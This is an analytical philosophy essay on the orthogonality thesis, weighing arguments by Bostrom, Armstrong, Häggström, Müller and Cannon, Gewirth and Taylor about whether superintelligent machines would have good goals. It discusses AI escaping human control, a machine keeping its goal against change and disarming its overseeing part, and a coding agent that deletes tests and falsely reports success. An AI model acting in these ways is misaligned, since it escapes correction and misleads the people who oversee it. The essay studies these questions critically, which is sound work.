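These exclusions cost the thesis little. Making paperclips is a simple goal that has nothing to do with the maker's intelligence.

The buildability version is that if people can build highly intelligent agents at all, they can build them with almost any final goal. This could be false even if the possibility version is true. Some arrangement of atoms would be a living dinosaur, but that doesn't mean anyone can make one. Similarly, training, artificial evolution or machines that design better machines might never produce some of the minds that could exist. Armstrong says his arguments make the buildability version more likely but do not prove it.

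He describes two ways it could fail. Under "incompleteness", there are large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have. Under "convergence", all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals, narrower than the range of motives people have today. Incompleteness alone would refute the buildability version, but people who reject the thesis often have convergence in mind.

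The likelihood version is the claim that high intelligence does not make good goals likely in the agents that people will actually build. Suppose people build a thousand highly intelligent machines and could have given each almost any goal, but 990 turn out to have good goals because training works better on machines that understand what their trainers want. The likelihood version would then be false, although the other two would be true.

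If a philosopher instead proved that no highly intelligent agent could want paperclips for their own sake, the proof would count against the possibility version. The likelihood version would be as plausible as before, because intelligent machines might still pursue one company's profits or one army's victory at everyone else's expense.

The same distinction applies to what Yang believed before she left Taiwan. If she meant that everyone intelligent enough does good, one selfish genius would prove her wrong. But she may have meant only that more intelligent people do more good on the whole, which could be true even if there are thousands of selfish geniuses.

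### The charge that writers switch versions

The word "orthogonal" makes the versions easy to confuse. Bostrom argues that dangerous superintelligent machines are possible. His argument doesn't support the conclusion that a machine's intelligence gives no clue to its goals, or that a superintelligent machine would almost certainly be dangerous. A reader may draw the first conclusion because statisticians use "orthogonal" for quantities with a correlation of zero, as in the discussion of the Luo factors, and Bostrom's graph can be understood in the same way. The reader may then draw the second because most imaginable goals have no place for human welfare.

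Critics accuse some writers of exploiting this confusion by relying on the likelihood version when they warn about AI, then defending the possibility version, which few people dispute, when challenged. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a similar complaint about how people use the paperclip maximiser. The essay accepts the example as an illustration that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but objects to using it to suggest that a machine would keep such a trivial goal through a long period of reflection, self-improvement and competition with other machines.

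Armstrong's wording is open to this confusion too. He writes that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. That could mean that intelligence rules out very few goals, or that learning how intelligent an agent is should hardly affect what we expect its goals to be. His arguments support only the first claim. But his practical lesson is modest. He warns designers that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they need to work carefully on the goals themselves. People can accept that warning without thinking that bad goals are likely.

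One can argue that AI is dangerous without switching between versions of the orthogonality thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes the thesis to mean that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. A separate premise in his account is that giving a system the right values is hard, or at least that it is hard to be confident of success before the system is in use. Tarsney is unsure whether this will turn out to be a hard problem.

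### Why Bostrom speaks of intelligence and not of rationality

Some philosophers use "rationality" in what Bostrom calls a "normatively thicker" sense, in which calling people rational is partly a judgement of what they want. Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday, though he has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and cares about his pain in the normal way when Tuesday comes. If Parfit is right that this indifference is irrational, a fully rational agent could not have it, and the claim that any degree of rationality can go with any goal would be false. A similar claim about skill in prediction and planning might still be true.

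The man is not quite as good an example of skilful planning as Bostrom needs. On Monday he would pay a pound to exchange a mild ache on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday. Once the agony began, he would pay another pound to change back. He would then be two pounds poorer and facing the same ache as at the start. A good planner would foresee this on Monday and either keep his money or make sure he couldn't change back. The man can plan well, but he has to plan around his own later wishes. A paperclip maker whose goal never changed would not have this problem.

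Bostrom applies the same reasoning to morality. If there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would have to act on them, then a fully rational agent would behave well. But a machine might be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty it needs to understand moral facts. This argument shows that the thesis survives if a machine can have one faculty without the other, but it doesn't show that this is possible.

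Bostrom wants to predict what systems will do, and for that it is enough that a system far short of full rationality could still be very powerful. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia article edited by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, uses the example of Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures around a star that capture its energy. If a machine can build those, people have the same reason to worry about its goals whatever philosophers call it.

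### The Humean argument

One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe certain things, such as that cruelty is wrong, and that these beliefs would give it good motives. Bostrom answers with a theory of motivation that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Greater intelligence by itself gives an agent only better beliefs and better ways of getting what it already wants.
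2. Beliefs alone cannot motivate action, which always requires some desire.
3. Therefore, greater intelligence by itself does not give an agent new final goals.

Hume thought that a passion was unreasonable only if it rested on a belief in something that doesn't exist, like a fear of ghosts, or led someone to choose means that wouldn't achieve their end. Otherwise, he held, reason cannot condemn it, even if a person prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense consists of predicting correctly and choosing suitable means, so it largely amounts to avoiding these two errors.

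Philosophers still dispute the second premise. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* describes two groups of opponents. One holds that some mental states, called "besires", are both beliefs and motives, and that moral beliefs may be among them. The other holds that some motivating states, such as intentions, are not simply desires or combinations of beliefs and desires.

*Moral Motivation* gives an everyday counterexample. People sometimes want to do something, judge that it would be unjust, and refrain because of that judgement. A Humean can reply that such people must also have wanted to avoid injustice. But if the only evidence for this desire is that they refrained, "desire" just means whatever moves people to act, and the premise is trivially true. The Humean needs independent evidence of the desire, such as a willingness to go out of one's way to prevent injustice.

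The first premise is also open to doubt. Perhaps any brain that is good at modelling other people also tends to feel for them. Hume's theory allows for this, because the motivation would still come from a desire. The Humean argument therefore shows, at most, that reasoning alone won't supply good goals. It gives no reason to expect intelligent agents to have bad goals, or even varied ones.

Bostrom also thinks that his thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs do motivate people on their own. For example, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, like a thief who believes he ought to confess but is too frightened of prison. This is possible only if there is a limit to how strongly such beliefs can motivate. The agent would also still have a slight motivation to do good. A paperclip maker of this kind might spare people whenever doing so didn't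 reduce the number of paperclips it could make.

An agent might also be highly intelligent without forming the motivating beliefs. A machine might accurately predict what people will call wrong without believing that anything is wrong, just as a zoologist can predict which mate a peahen will choose without sharing her preference.

Finally, engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs or desires, yet make it pursue whatever goal they like. We would then need to define a goal without mentioning desires. Armstrong's rough definition is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if a machine ends up making ice cream whatever its circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

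### The construction argument

The most direct argument for the thesis describes how to build the agents in question. In decision theory, an ideal agent chooses the action *a* that gives the highest value of

Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *s*. P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*s*), the utility, is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. Predicting the outcomes is the job of P, and ranking them is the job of U. To give the agent a different goal, a programmer replaces U and leaves P alone.

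Suppose a machine controls the gate of a dam during heavy rain. A village lies on one side of the valley and an empty paperclip factory on the other. The machine gives these probabilities:

| | Village floods | Factory floods | Neither floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Keep it shut | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The machine's builders set the utility of a flooded village at −100, a flooded factory at −1 and no flood at 0. Opening the gate has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−100) + 0.7 × (−1) = −10.7. Keeping it shut has an expected utility of 0.6 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−1) = −60.1, so the machine opens the gate.

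Now someone changes the utilities to 0 for the village and −100 for the factory. Opening the gate then has an expected utility of −70 and keeping it shut −10, so the machine keeps the gate shut and the village will probably flood. The machine's forecasts haven't changed, and it is no less intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true for machines built like this, with a utility function that programmers supply separately. Tarsney notes that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. But the formula is easy to use only because the example has two actions and three outcomes. Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, objects that no real agent could carry out the full calculation in a complex environment. An agent able to do so would already be extremely intelligent, so the formula doesn't show that every goal is possible for a limited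 mind, or that such a mind could keep the same goal as it became more intelligent.

Armstrong argues from ideal agents to real ones by imagining a designer with impossibly large resources and some goal G, who sets out to build the best machine for achieving G in our world. If the designer succeeds, a highly intelligent real machine with goal G can exist. But anyone who doubts that such a machine is possible will also doubt that the designer would succeed.

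The argument also assumes that goals are a separate part of the machine. *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that this is true of some designs, which have a separate world model, planner and reward function, any of which engineers can swap. But engineers often train a neural network to choose actions directly. A network trained to protect the village might learn to open the gate whenever the river reaches a certain height, without learning to forecast floods. It would then contain no forecasts that could serve a new goal, and the rule it had learned would be a disaster for the factory. Engineers accept this inflexibility because planning every step afresh takes far more computing power.

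*Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes the claim that a machine can switch between goals while it is running from the claim that a machine can be designed for any goal. A network whose goals can't be separated from the rest of it counts against the first claim but not the second, because engineers could train another network from scratch with a different reward. Whether that network would acquire the goal its trainers intended is a separate question. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from goals more generally, arguing that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

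Taylor adds that even when an agent fits the formula, its behaviour may not reveal which part is belief and which is goal. Suppose a machine assigns a probability of 0.2 to a storm. It can strengthen a dam at a cost of 10, or leave it and lose 100 if the storm comes. The expected loss from leaving it is 20, so the machine strengthens the dam. A second machine assigns the storm a probability of one in three but gives half as much weight to everything that happens in a storm. Its expected cost of strengthening is about 8.3, and its expected loss from leaving the dam is about 16.7. Both figures are the first machine's divided by 1.2. The same scaling applies to any other choice that doesn't affect the weather, so the two machines act alike in all such choices.

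Taylor argues that if beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, and intelligence changes beliefs, we should doubt that it leaves values unchanged. She considers this argument weaker than her point about the impossible calculation. The argument does give us a good reason not to infer a machine's final goals from its behavior. But a programmer who writes the probabilities and utilities in separate files can still change one without changing the other.

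### Whether strange goals are harder to pursue

Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, which is roughly the possibility version, from a strong form. In the strong form, an agent that pursues a strange goal faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But an agent can make paperclips, and according to the strong form, its thinking doesn't have to be twisted or complicated for it to want them.

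The argument begins with aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and would still remember to eat and plan ahead. The calculation of which actions yield the most paperclips doesn't depend on why anyone wants them. So another mind could do the same calculation and act on the answer simply because it wanted paperclips. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument about tiny titanium cubes in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that pursuing a goal for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means to something else.

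The argument from payment is stronger than imagining a brilliant paperclip maker, because it at least starts with a calculation that people could do. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* observes that we can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who denies evolution, but we still expect an advanced AI to work out that evolution happened. Perhaps it would also work out that some things aren't worth doing. This comparison assumes that an agent can discover what is worth doing the way it discovers a biological fact, and that the discovery would change what the agent wants. Humeans deny the second assumption.

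Arbital accepts that the strong form would be false if a paperclip maker needed a blind spot to stop it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the blind spot made it worse at thinking in general. People making paperclips for the aliens would need no blind spot, so they could be more intelligent than the machine. Arbital also accepts that any special difficulty in continuing to want paperclips, or in building successors that want them, would refute the strong form.

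*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* claims that there is such a difficulty. As a machine's understanding of physics deepens, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip, and rivals that value intelligence itself may not have to do this work. Some of this difficulty comes from the goal itself, though, because people paid by the aliens for each paperclip would also have to know what counted as one.

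Taylor raises a different problem with the strong form, which she takes to imply that an agent's program is roughly as long as the code needed for its intelligence plus the code needed for its goal. But some goals might reuse machinery that the intelligence needs anyway. For example, a mind that thinks by comparing mathematical structures could value certain structures with very little extra code. Such goals would require less additional code than others, so the strong form would be false, but agents with goals that require more could still exist.

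Even if the strong form is true, people may be unable to give a machine the goal they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their supplement that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. They think current methods favour strange, unintended preferences, but they present this as a separate argument.

### What someone who denies the thesis must accept

Armstrong also defends the possibility version by asking what would follow if it were false. There would be some goal G that no highly capable real-world agent could have. A human society with huge resources and a million years could not design such an agent, even if a powerful being threatened to destroy everyone for failing. No system of rewards could train one, and no environment could cause one to evolve. Since Armstrong counts a whole society as an agent, a rich society determined to achieve G could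 not do so either.

Most of these consequences add nothing to the original denial, though they sound extravagant. If perpetual motion is impossible, it is impossible even for a society with a million years to try, and that is no reason to doubt the physics. The determined society is a more persuasive example, because we know that societies can organise around very different projects. But its members may be working for pay, glory or a place in heaven, in which case the project is only a means for them.

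Armstrong argues against convergence by pointing out that builders who wanted a machine with goal G would try to stop its goals from changing, so convergence requires nearly all of them to fail, whatever precautions they took. He also asks why their failures would lead to the same few goals, since failed attempts usually go wrong in different ways. He admits that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness, because some kinds of goal might be impossible even if most are not.

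He then considers an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. If people could build one, they could connect it to a less intelligent machine with goal G. That machine would ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served G, so the pair would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Armstrong infers that anyone who rejects the thesis must think oracles impossible. But someone who believes that great intelligence brings good goals may accept that conclusion, and expect the supposed oracle to refuse to explain how to turn a city into paperclips.

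### The range of human motives

Armstrong's remaining argument is that if people can build AI of human-level intelligence, then for any goal a person has had, they can probably build an AI with a similar goal. This would follow directly if the AI were a digital copy of that person's brain. Since people include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, human-level machines could have a wide range of goals.

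Armstrong suggests extending the range further by rewarding a copy of a saint for ever more saintly behaviour, or by taking a charity worker devoted to saving distant lives and replacing "saving lives" with "making paperclips". He calls the replacement more speculative. He also observes that people with a gun to their heads will use all their usual ability to do almost anything. Engineers could build a similar threat into a single machine, with a simple part that counts paperclips and threatens to erase the intelligent part if the count is too low.

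The whole machine would have paperclips as a goal by Armstrong's ice-cream test. But the intelligent part's only goal would be to survive, and the more intelligent it was, the more likely it would be to find a way to disarm the other part. Armstrong suggests that if the intelligent part resembled a human being, it would soon adopt the paperclip goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors.

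How wide human variety seems depends on what we compare it with. Armstrong calls it vast. Bostrom thinks human minds form a small cluster among all possible minds, with even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill close together. If he is right, human variety gives us little idea of what very different minds could want.

Armstrong also lists famous scientists to suggest that high intelligence has little effect on people's ethics. Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii ran Japan's biological weapons programme in the Second World War. These examples show that highly intelligent people can have very different characters, but not that intelligence has little effect, because even a fairly strong correlation between intelligence and good conduct would leave more than enough exceptions for such a list.

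## Arguments that intelligence constrains goals, and the replies

Shirō Ishii was highly intelligent by human standards, but Bostrom's thesis also covers machines far more intelligent than any scientist. Someone who believes that enough intelligence brings good goals can reply that Ishii did not have enough. Critics of the orthogonality thesis have tried to explain how a superintelligent agent would differ. It might discover moral facts, find that it contradicts itself by harming others, see that its goal is not worth pursuing, or need values to think at all.

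### Moral knowledge

The most familiar argument is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would find out what is right and then do it:

1. Some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find out which acts these are.
3. Anyone who knows that an act is wrong has some motive not to do it.
4. In a sufficiently intelligent agent, no other motive would be stronger.
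5. Therefore, a sufficiently intelligent agent would not knowingly do wrong.

The first premise is moral realism and the third is motivational internalism. A philosopher can accept either without the other. A realist may think that cruelty is objectively wrong and that a sadist can know this without feeling any reluctance to be cruel. Someone who denies that there are moral facts may still think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude against it, and that this attitude is a kind of motive.

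In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) calls the whole combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because philosophers dispute every part of it. If someone gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it is about 13 per cent.

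In *Against Coercion*, published in November 2026, Sekatskaya (2026) defends a weaker claim. She compares moral truths with mathematical ones. A correct proof is correct whether a person, a machine or an alien works it out. If morality is like this, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that people and AI will agree about values. She doesn't think it is certain, because moral realism doesn't specify what the moral truths are or how to discover them. She also denies that recognizing an obligation forces anyone to fulfil it. People can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and in her view they deserve blame only because they can.

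So Sekatskaya does not rely on the fourth premise. Yet she also writes that an AI that is "a genuine moral agent" will adopt the objectively correct values whatever its designers want. These claims are consistent only if "a genuine moral agent" means one that already cares about doing right, and the dispute is about whether a superintelligent machine would care.

The argument depends most on internalism. Häggström considers a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. The machine might work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce pleasure and increase suffering. Häggström thinks the machine could accept this and go ahead anyway, because its goal is to win at Go, not to obey commandments or prevent suffering.

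A defender of internalism can answer that the machine has learned only that killing breaks a commandment or causes suffering, and that it would have a motive not to kill if it grasped that killing is wrong. But if having the motive is part of grasping that something is wrong, the second premise becomes doubtful, because a machine, like the zoologist studying peahens, might predict moral judgements without making any. A superintelligent machine would probably have moral knowledge if that means knowing facts such as how much people suffer, but it might not care about those facts, and it might never acquire moral knowledge if that includes caring.

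Even if a sound argument showed that intelligent agents would have morally correct goals, those goals might not include keeping us alive. Häggström points out that Bostrom has considered what would follow if the true morality were to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligent machine would then have strong reasons to turn matter into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are unlikely to be that arrangement. Bostrom suggests a compromise if people can still choose the machine's values, which is to let it convert almost all of the accessible universe but leave the Milky Way to people.

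In its strongest form, the argument would refute the possibility version of the thesis, because it would mean that no sufficiently intelligent agent could act on a final goal it knew to be wicked. Sekatskaya's claim threatens only the likelihood version, because a decent chance that intelligent machines will discover and adopt good values still allows for machines that don't.

### Gewirth's argument from consistency

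An agent that cares nothing for morality may still want to avoid contradicting itself. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that this was enough to commit it to respecting others. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains, he argued in 1978 that human rights follow from claims that every rational agent necessarily makes. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, applied the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines at least as capable as people across the board. In outline, each agent must reason as follows:

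1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good, by my own standards.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. I claim this right because I am an agent with purposes, so I must grant the same right to every other agent with purposes.

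Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to act in accord with other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own.

Gewirth defended the fifth step by asking what happens if the agent refuses to claim the right. Course notes from Pomona College (2021) reconstruct his answer from the agent's point of view. If I have no such right, others may interfere with my freedom and well-being, so it is permissible for me not to have them. But I have already accepted that I must have freedom and well-being. Gewirth took this to be a contradiction.

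The sixth step is meant to stop an agent from claiming the right on special grounds, such as being an American or, for a machine, being superintelligent. A machine that claimed the right because of its superior intelligence would have to accept that it would lose the right by becoming less intelligent. Yet it would still have purposes then, and would still need freedom and well-being to achieve them.

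Many critics reject the fifth step because needing something is different from having a right to it. Suppose a paperclip machine and a hospital depend on one generator that can't supply both. The machine needs the electricity and will resist anyone who tries to cut it off, but it can do so without thinking that the doctors have any duty to leave the generator alone. "I must have it" and "they may take it" can both be true, because the first describes what the machine needs and the second means that no rule forbids the doctors from taking it.

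Gewirth replied to critics that the right is at first only prudential, meaning that the agent claims it on the basis of its own needs. It becomes moral when the agent sees that others have the same basis for claiming it. According to the philosopher Per Bauhn, this move has drawn much criticism, and the generator example shows why. If "the doctors ought to leave the generator alone" means only that this would serve the machine's purposes, then consistency requires the machine to admit that its leaving the generator alone would serve the doctors' purposes, but it can admit this and still take the electricity. If "ought" means that the doctors have a reason to comply whatever their purposes are, then the machine's needs alone didn't justify the claim.

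A computer has checked a version of the argument. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated it into formal logic and proved the conclusion with Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof. An ordinary laptop can check the whole thing in under a second. But they first had to add several premises that Gewirth had not stated, including one about goodness. Without some of the logical detail, it amounts to this:

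If agent *a* necessarily regards *X* as good, and *X* is possible, then *X* ought to be the case.

The first half of this premise is about what one agent values, but the "ought" in the second half does not refer to that agent. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the obligation as instrumental and as holding from the agent's own perspective. But their formal symbol for "ought" does not record whose purposes the obligation serves, and they derive duties for everyone else from it. Anyone who rejects Gewirth's fifth step will reject this premise for the same reason. The proof is still useful because it shows exactly what a critic has to deny.

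*Safety without alignment* (2023), a later version of Kornai's proposal, welcomes the formal proof and holds that if Gewirth's argument succeeds, his principle binds any human or AGI. Kornai had hoped for a guarantee like those in mathematics, where no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, however intelligent it is and whatever it wants. But a machine can break Gewirth's principle, and at worst it contradicts itself. Kornai concedes that this is a mild penalty, since people live with contradictions all the time. He also worries that a machine might not recognize humans as agents with purposes, much as people tend to regard a goldfish as little more than an automaton.

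If the argument were sound, it would limit how an agent may pursue its goals more than which goals it can have. A machine could still want paperclips for their own sake, so long as it made them without harming anyone. The argument would count against the possibility version only for goals that an agent can't pursue without violating others' rights, and only if great intelligence made agents unable to tolerate a contradiction. Kornai nevertheless thinks an error-free proof would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for machines able to understand the proof.

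### Reflection on goals

People sometimes give up a goal because they have thought about it and decided that it isn't worth pursuing. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that a superintelligent machine should be able to do this too. Put a little more firmly than they put it, their reasoning is:

1. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which means surpassing people in virtually every kind of thinking.
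2. Reflecting on one's goals, including on ethical grounds, is one kind of thinking.
3. An agent that reflected on its goals much better than people do would revise the bad ones.
4. Therefore, a machine able to escape human control would not keep a bad final goal.

Müller and Cannon attack what they call the standard argument that AI might wipe out humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the first is true of general intelligence, and the second is true only of instrumental intelligence. If so, the argument is invalid, because its premises use "intelligence" in different senses.

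Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a chess program, which has no information about anything outside the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that it could win more games by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. They ask why a machine that can think this far beyond the board would never ask whether winning at chess matters. An adult playing a small child can see that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and may let the child win.

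Häggström denies the third premise. A machine needs some standard to judge whether its goal is a good one, and the only standard it has is its present goal. If a paperclip maker considers devoting itself to preserving ecosystems instead, it will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and will nearly always find that keeping its goal leads to more. So a machine can keep its goal no matter how intelligently it reflects on it.

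Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful machine can read the paperclip maker's code and orders it to care about ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the other machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the other machine will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker changes its goal because doing so produces the most paperclips. The change doesn't depend on the new goal being morally better, and a machine could just as easily give up a good goal for a similar reason.

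Sekatskaya relies on the same tendency to keep one's goals when she argues that a machine might stay good. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward, and a machine that identified with humane values might likewise refuse to delete those values. But a paperclip maker would have the same reason to refuse a pill that made it compassionate, because the tendency protects whatever values an agent already has.

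Müller and Cannon might reply that some thoughts are true whatever an agent's goal is. They list several that they think must be beyond a superintelligent machine's reach for the standard argument to work, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. Anyone can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes people less likely to conclude that it is. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", a Go machine may correctly judge that keeping promises is no better. If it means "morally better", the machine may agree and still not care. To rule that out, Müller and Cannon need internalism, so the reflection argument depends on the same premise as the argument from moral knowledge.

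Häggström is right that the argument is valid, because both premises can use "intelligence" in the same instrumental sense. A machine that was superb at finding means in every kind of situation would have to understand people, politics and ethics, but it could use all this understanding to pursue a single goal. Müller and Cannon can still object that understanding so much would change the machine's goals, but that would be a reason to think the second premise is false, not that the argument is invalid.

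The standard argument has a gap, however, because its second premise is only the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis, which gives no reason to expect bad goals. Häggström argues that some risk remains as long as no one can be certain of the Moral Realism Tall Order. Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity if the Tall Order is false, and none if it is true. Giving the Tall Order a 30 per cent chance of being true then lowers the overall risk to 14 per cent. But the 20 per cent estimate has to be based on evidence about how people build machines.

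Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that human beings reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström suggests that people do this because they are confused, since they have no clear view of their final goals and may not have any. A man who has spent years collecting stamps may decide that it was a waste, because he also cares about his friends and has neglected them. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no other concern that could make its work seem a waste.

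But engineers may well build machines more like the stamp collector, with many half-formed goals that conflict. Häggström assumes a stable final goal in his reply, and admits that this is somewhat circular when the question is whether such a goal could survive great intelligence. Reflection could change muddled goals a great deal. Whether it would improve them depends on what else the machine cares about, just as the stamp collector changed his mind because he cared about his friends. The reflection argument would refute the possibility version if general intelligence always corrected bad goals, but the human evidence at most challenges the likelihood version.

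### Proposals for a separate wisdom layer

An intelligent machine might never question its goal, so designers could give that job to another part of the system. In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) defines intelligence as the ability to optimize within a goal, and wisdom as the ability to ask whether the goal should be optimized at all. In his design, a wisdom layer sits above the system's planner. Before the system acts, the layer spells out how far ahead it is counting consequences, whose interests it is counting, and which losses would be irreversible. It passes hard cases to people, who can revise its values.

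Chang describes a coding agent whose user asks it to clean up a project. The agent deletes the tests that would have revealed faults in the code, removes some inconvenient files and reports success. He thinks the agent is intelligent enough to carry out the instruction but not wise enough to know what to leave alone.

He argues for separating intelligence from wisdom partly on the basis of the orthogonality thesis, which he takes to be true and which would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. His proposal therefore can't count as further evidence for the thesis. His opponents say that a sufficiently intelligent system would look far ahead and avoid irreversible losses anyway, since these affect its success at almost anything.

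They are partly right. Another of Chang's examples is a patient who treats back pain with painkillers while the underlying injury gets worse. The patient wants a healthy back but has chosen a bad means to it, so he lacks instrumental intelligence. Choosing whose interests to count is different, because a planner can foresee every effect on strangers a hundred years ahead and still give those effects no weight. Chang says the boundary between wisdom and intelligence isn't sharp, and of the things he calls wisdom, only choosing whose interests to count falls clearly outside intelligence in Bostrom's sense. A designer who can add concern for strangers in a separate layer can also leave it out, so a working system with such a layer would support the buildability version of the orthogonality thesis.

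### Intelligence that develops with values

Instead of asking what a finished mind would conclude, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* considers how minds come to be intelligent. Its argument against separating intelligence from values has four steps:

1. In any realistic situation, an agent has far too many possible courses of action to examine them all.
2. An intelligent agent must therefore ignore most of them and attend to what is relevant.
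3. An agent needs values to tell what is relevant.
4. Therefore, real intelligence always comes with values and can't vary independently of them.

The numbers behind the first step are enormous. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to write a 500-word answer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Living things cope because they have evolved quick ways to rule options out. An animal that tastes a bitter berry spits it out without working through the possible consequences. The bitter taste is both a prediction that the berry may be poisonous and a judgement that eating it would be bad.

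This is a good reason to think that intelligence needs some values, but it doesn't show that those values must be good. A burglar looking at a house notices the open window and the empty drive, while a firefighter notices the gas meter and the overhead cables. Neither could do his work if he had to consider every brick, and the burglar's values guide his attention as well as the firefighter's do. Similarly, a hawk is quick to spot a vole because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, which didn't require the hawk to care about the vole.

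Chess also shows that an agent can learn what is relevant to almost any goal. The program AlphaZero faced the same astronomical number of sequences, and it became far better than any human player by playing against itself, with winning as its only goal. Engineers could instead train a program for the variant in which each player tries to lose all his pieces. That program would learn to consider quite different moves, and neither program could easily play the other's game. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is therefore right that skill and values can develop together and then be hard to separate. But the engineers could choose either goal at the start, which is all the buildability version requires.

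*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also argues that a machine with one overriding goal could never cope with the real world. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to plan for hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs, nesting birds and endless other things. However, the managers of a paperclip factory can't list every obstacle either. They plan for the likely ones, and a dangerous machine would only have to do this better than the people trying to stop it.

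Living things have many competing values that hold one another in check, and perhaps every highly intelligent agent needs such a mixture. That would count against the possibility version for an agent that cares only about paperclips, but it would not rule out agents with many bad goals, or with a mixture of good and bad ones. A gangster may want money, respect, good food and a safe home for his children, and this variety may make him more adaptable.

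The claim that intelligent agents would develop good values in particular needs a further argument. Sekatskaya suggests convergent evolution, the process by which sharks and dolphins separately acquired streamlined bodies. Any social species is likely to develop a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. Machines that had to cooperate might develop similar rules. But a rule that arises this way protects those whose cooperation the group needs. Sekatskaya asks why a machine that no longer needed people would keep the rule, and answers that the machine must already identify with the values behind it.

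*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives another reason, which applies only to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from text that people have written, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge. Ability and decent values might therefore go together in them. That would count against the likelihood version as long as people build AI this way. The other two versions would still hold, since a system might learn as much from a different source, or from text selected for its cruelty.

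### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, who objected that no real agent could carry out the full calculation of expected utility, rejects both complete independence and complete convergence. According to her obliqueness thesis, minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that don't change, but greater intelligence doesn't lead every mind to the same values either. The name refers to oblique lines in geometry, which are neither parallel nor perpendicular to each other.

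One of her reasons is that an agent's goals depend on the concepts it uses to understand the world, and greater intelligence can change those concepts. Suppose a woman's final goal is to please the spirits of her ancestors, and she becomes convinced that there are no spirits. She might tend the graves in memory of the dead, devote herself to her living relatives, or stop caring about her ancestors. Her new belief makes it hard to carry on as before, but it doesn't determine what she will want next.

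A defender of the orthogonality thesis can say that a person may still want to please someone she has learned never existed, while knowing that she can't. Armstrong allows for impossible goals of this kind. But few people would keep such a goal, and an agent whose goals rest on mistaken concepts may have no obvious way to keep those goals unchanged.

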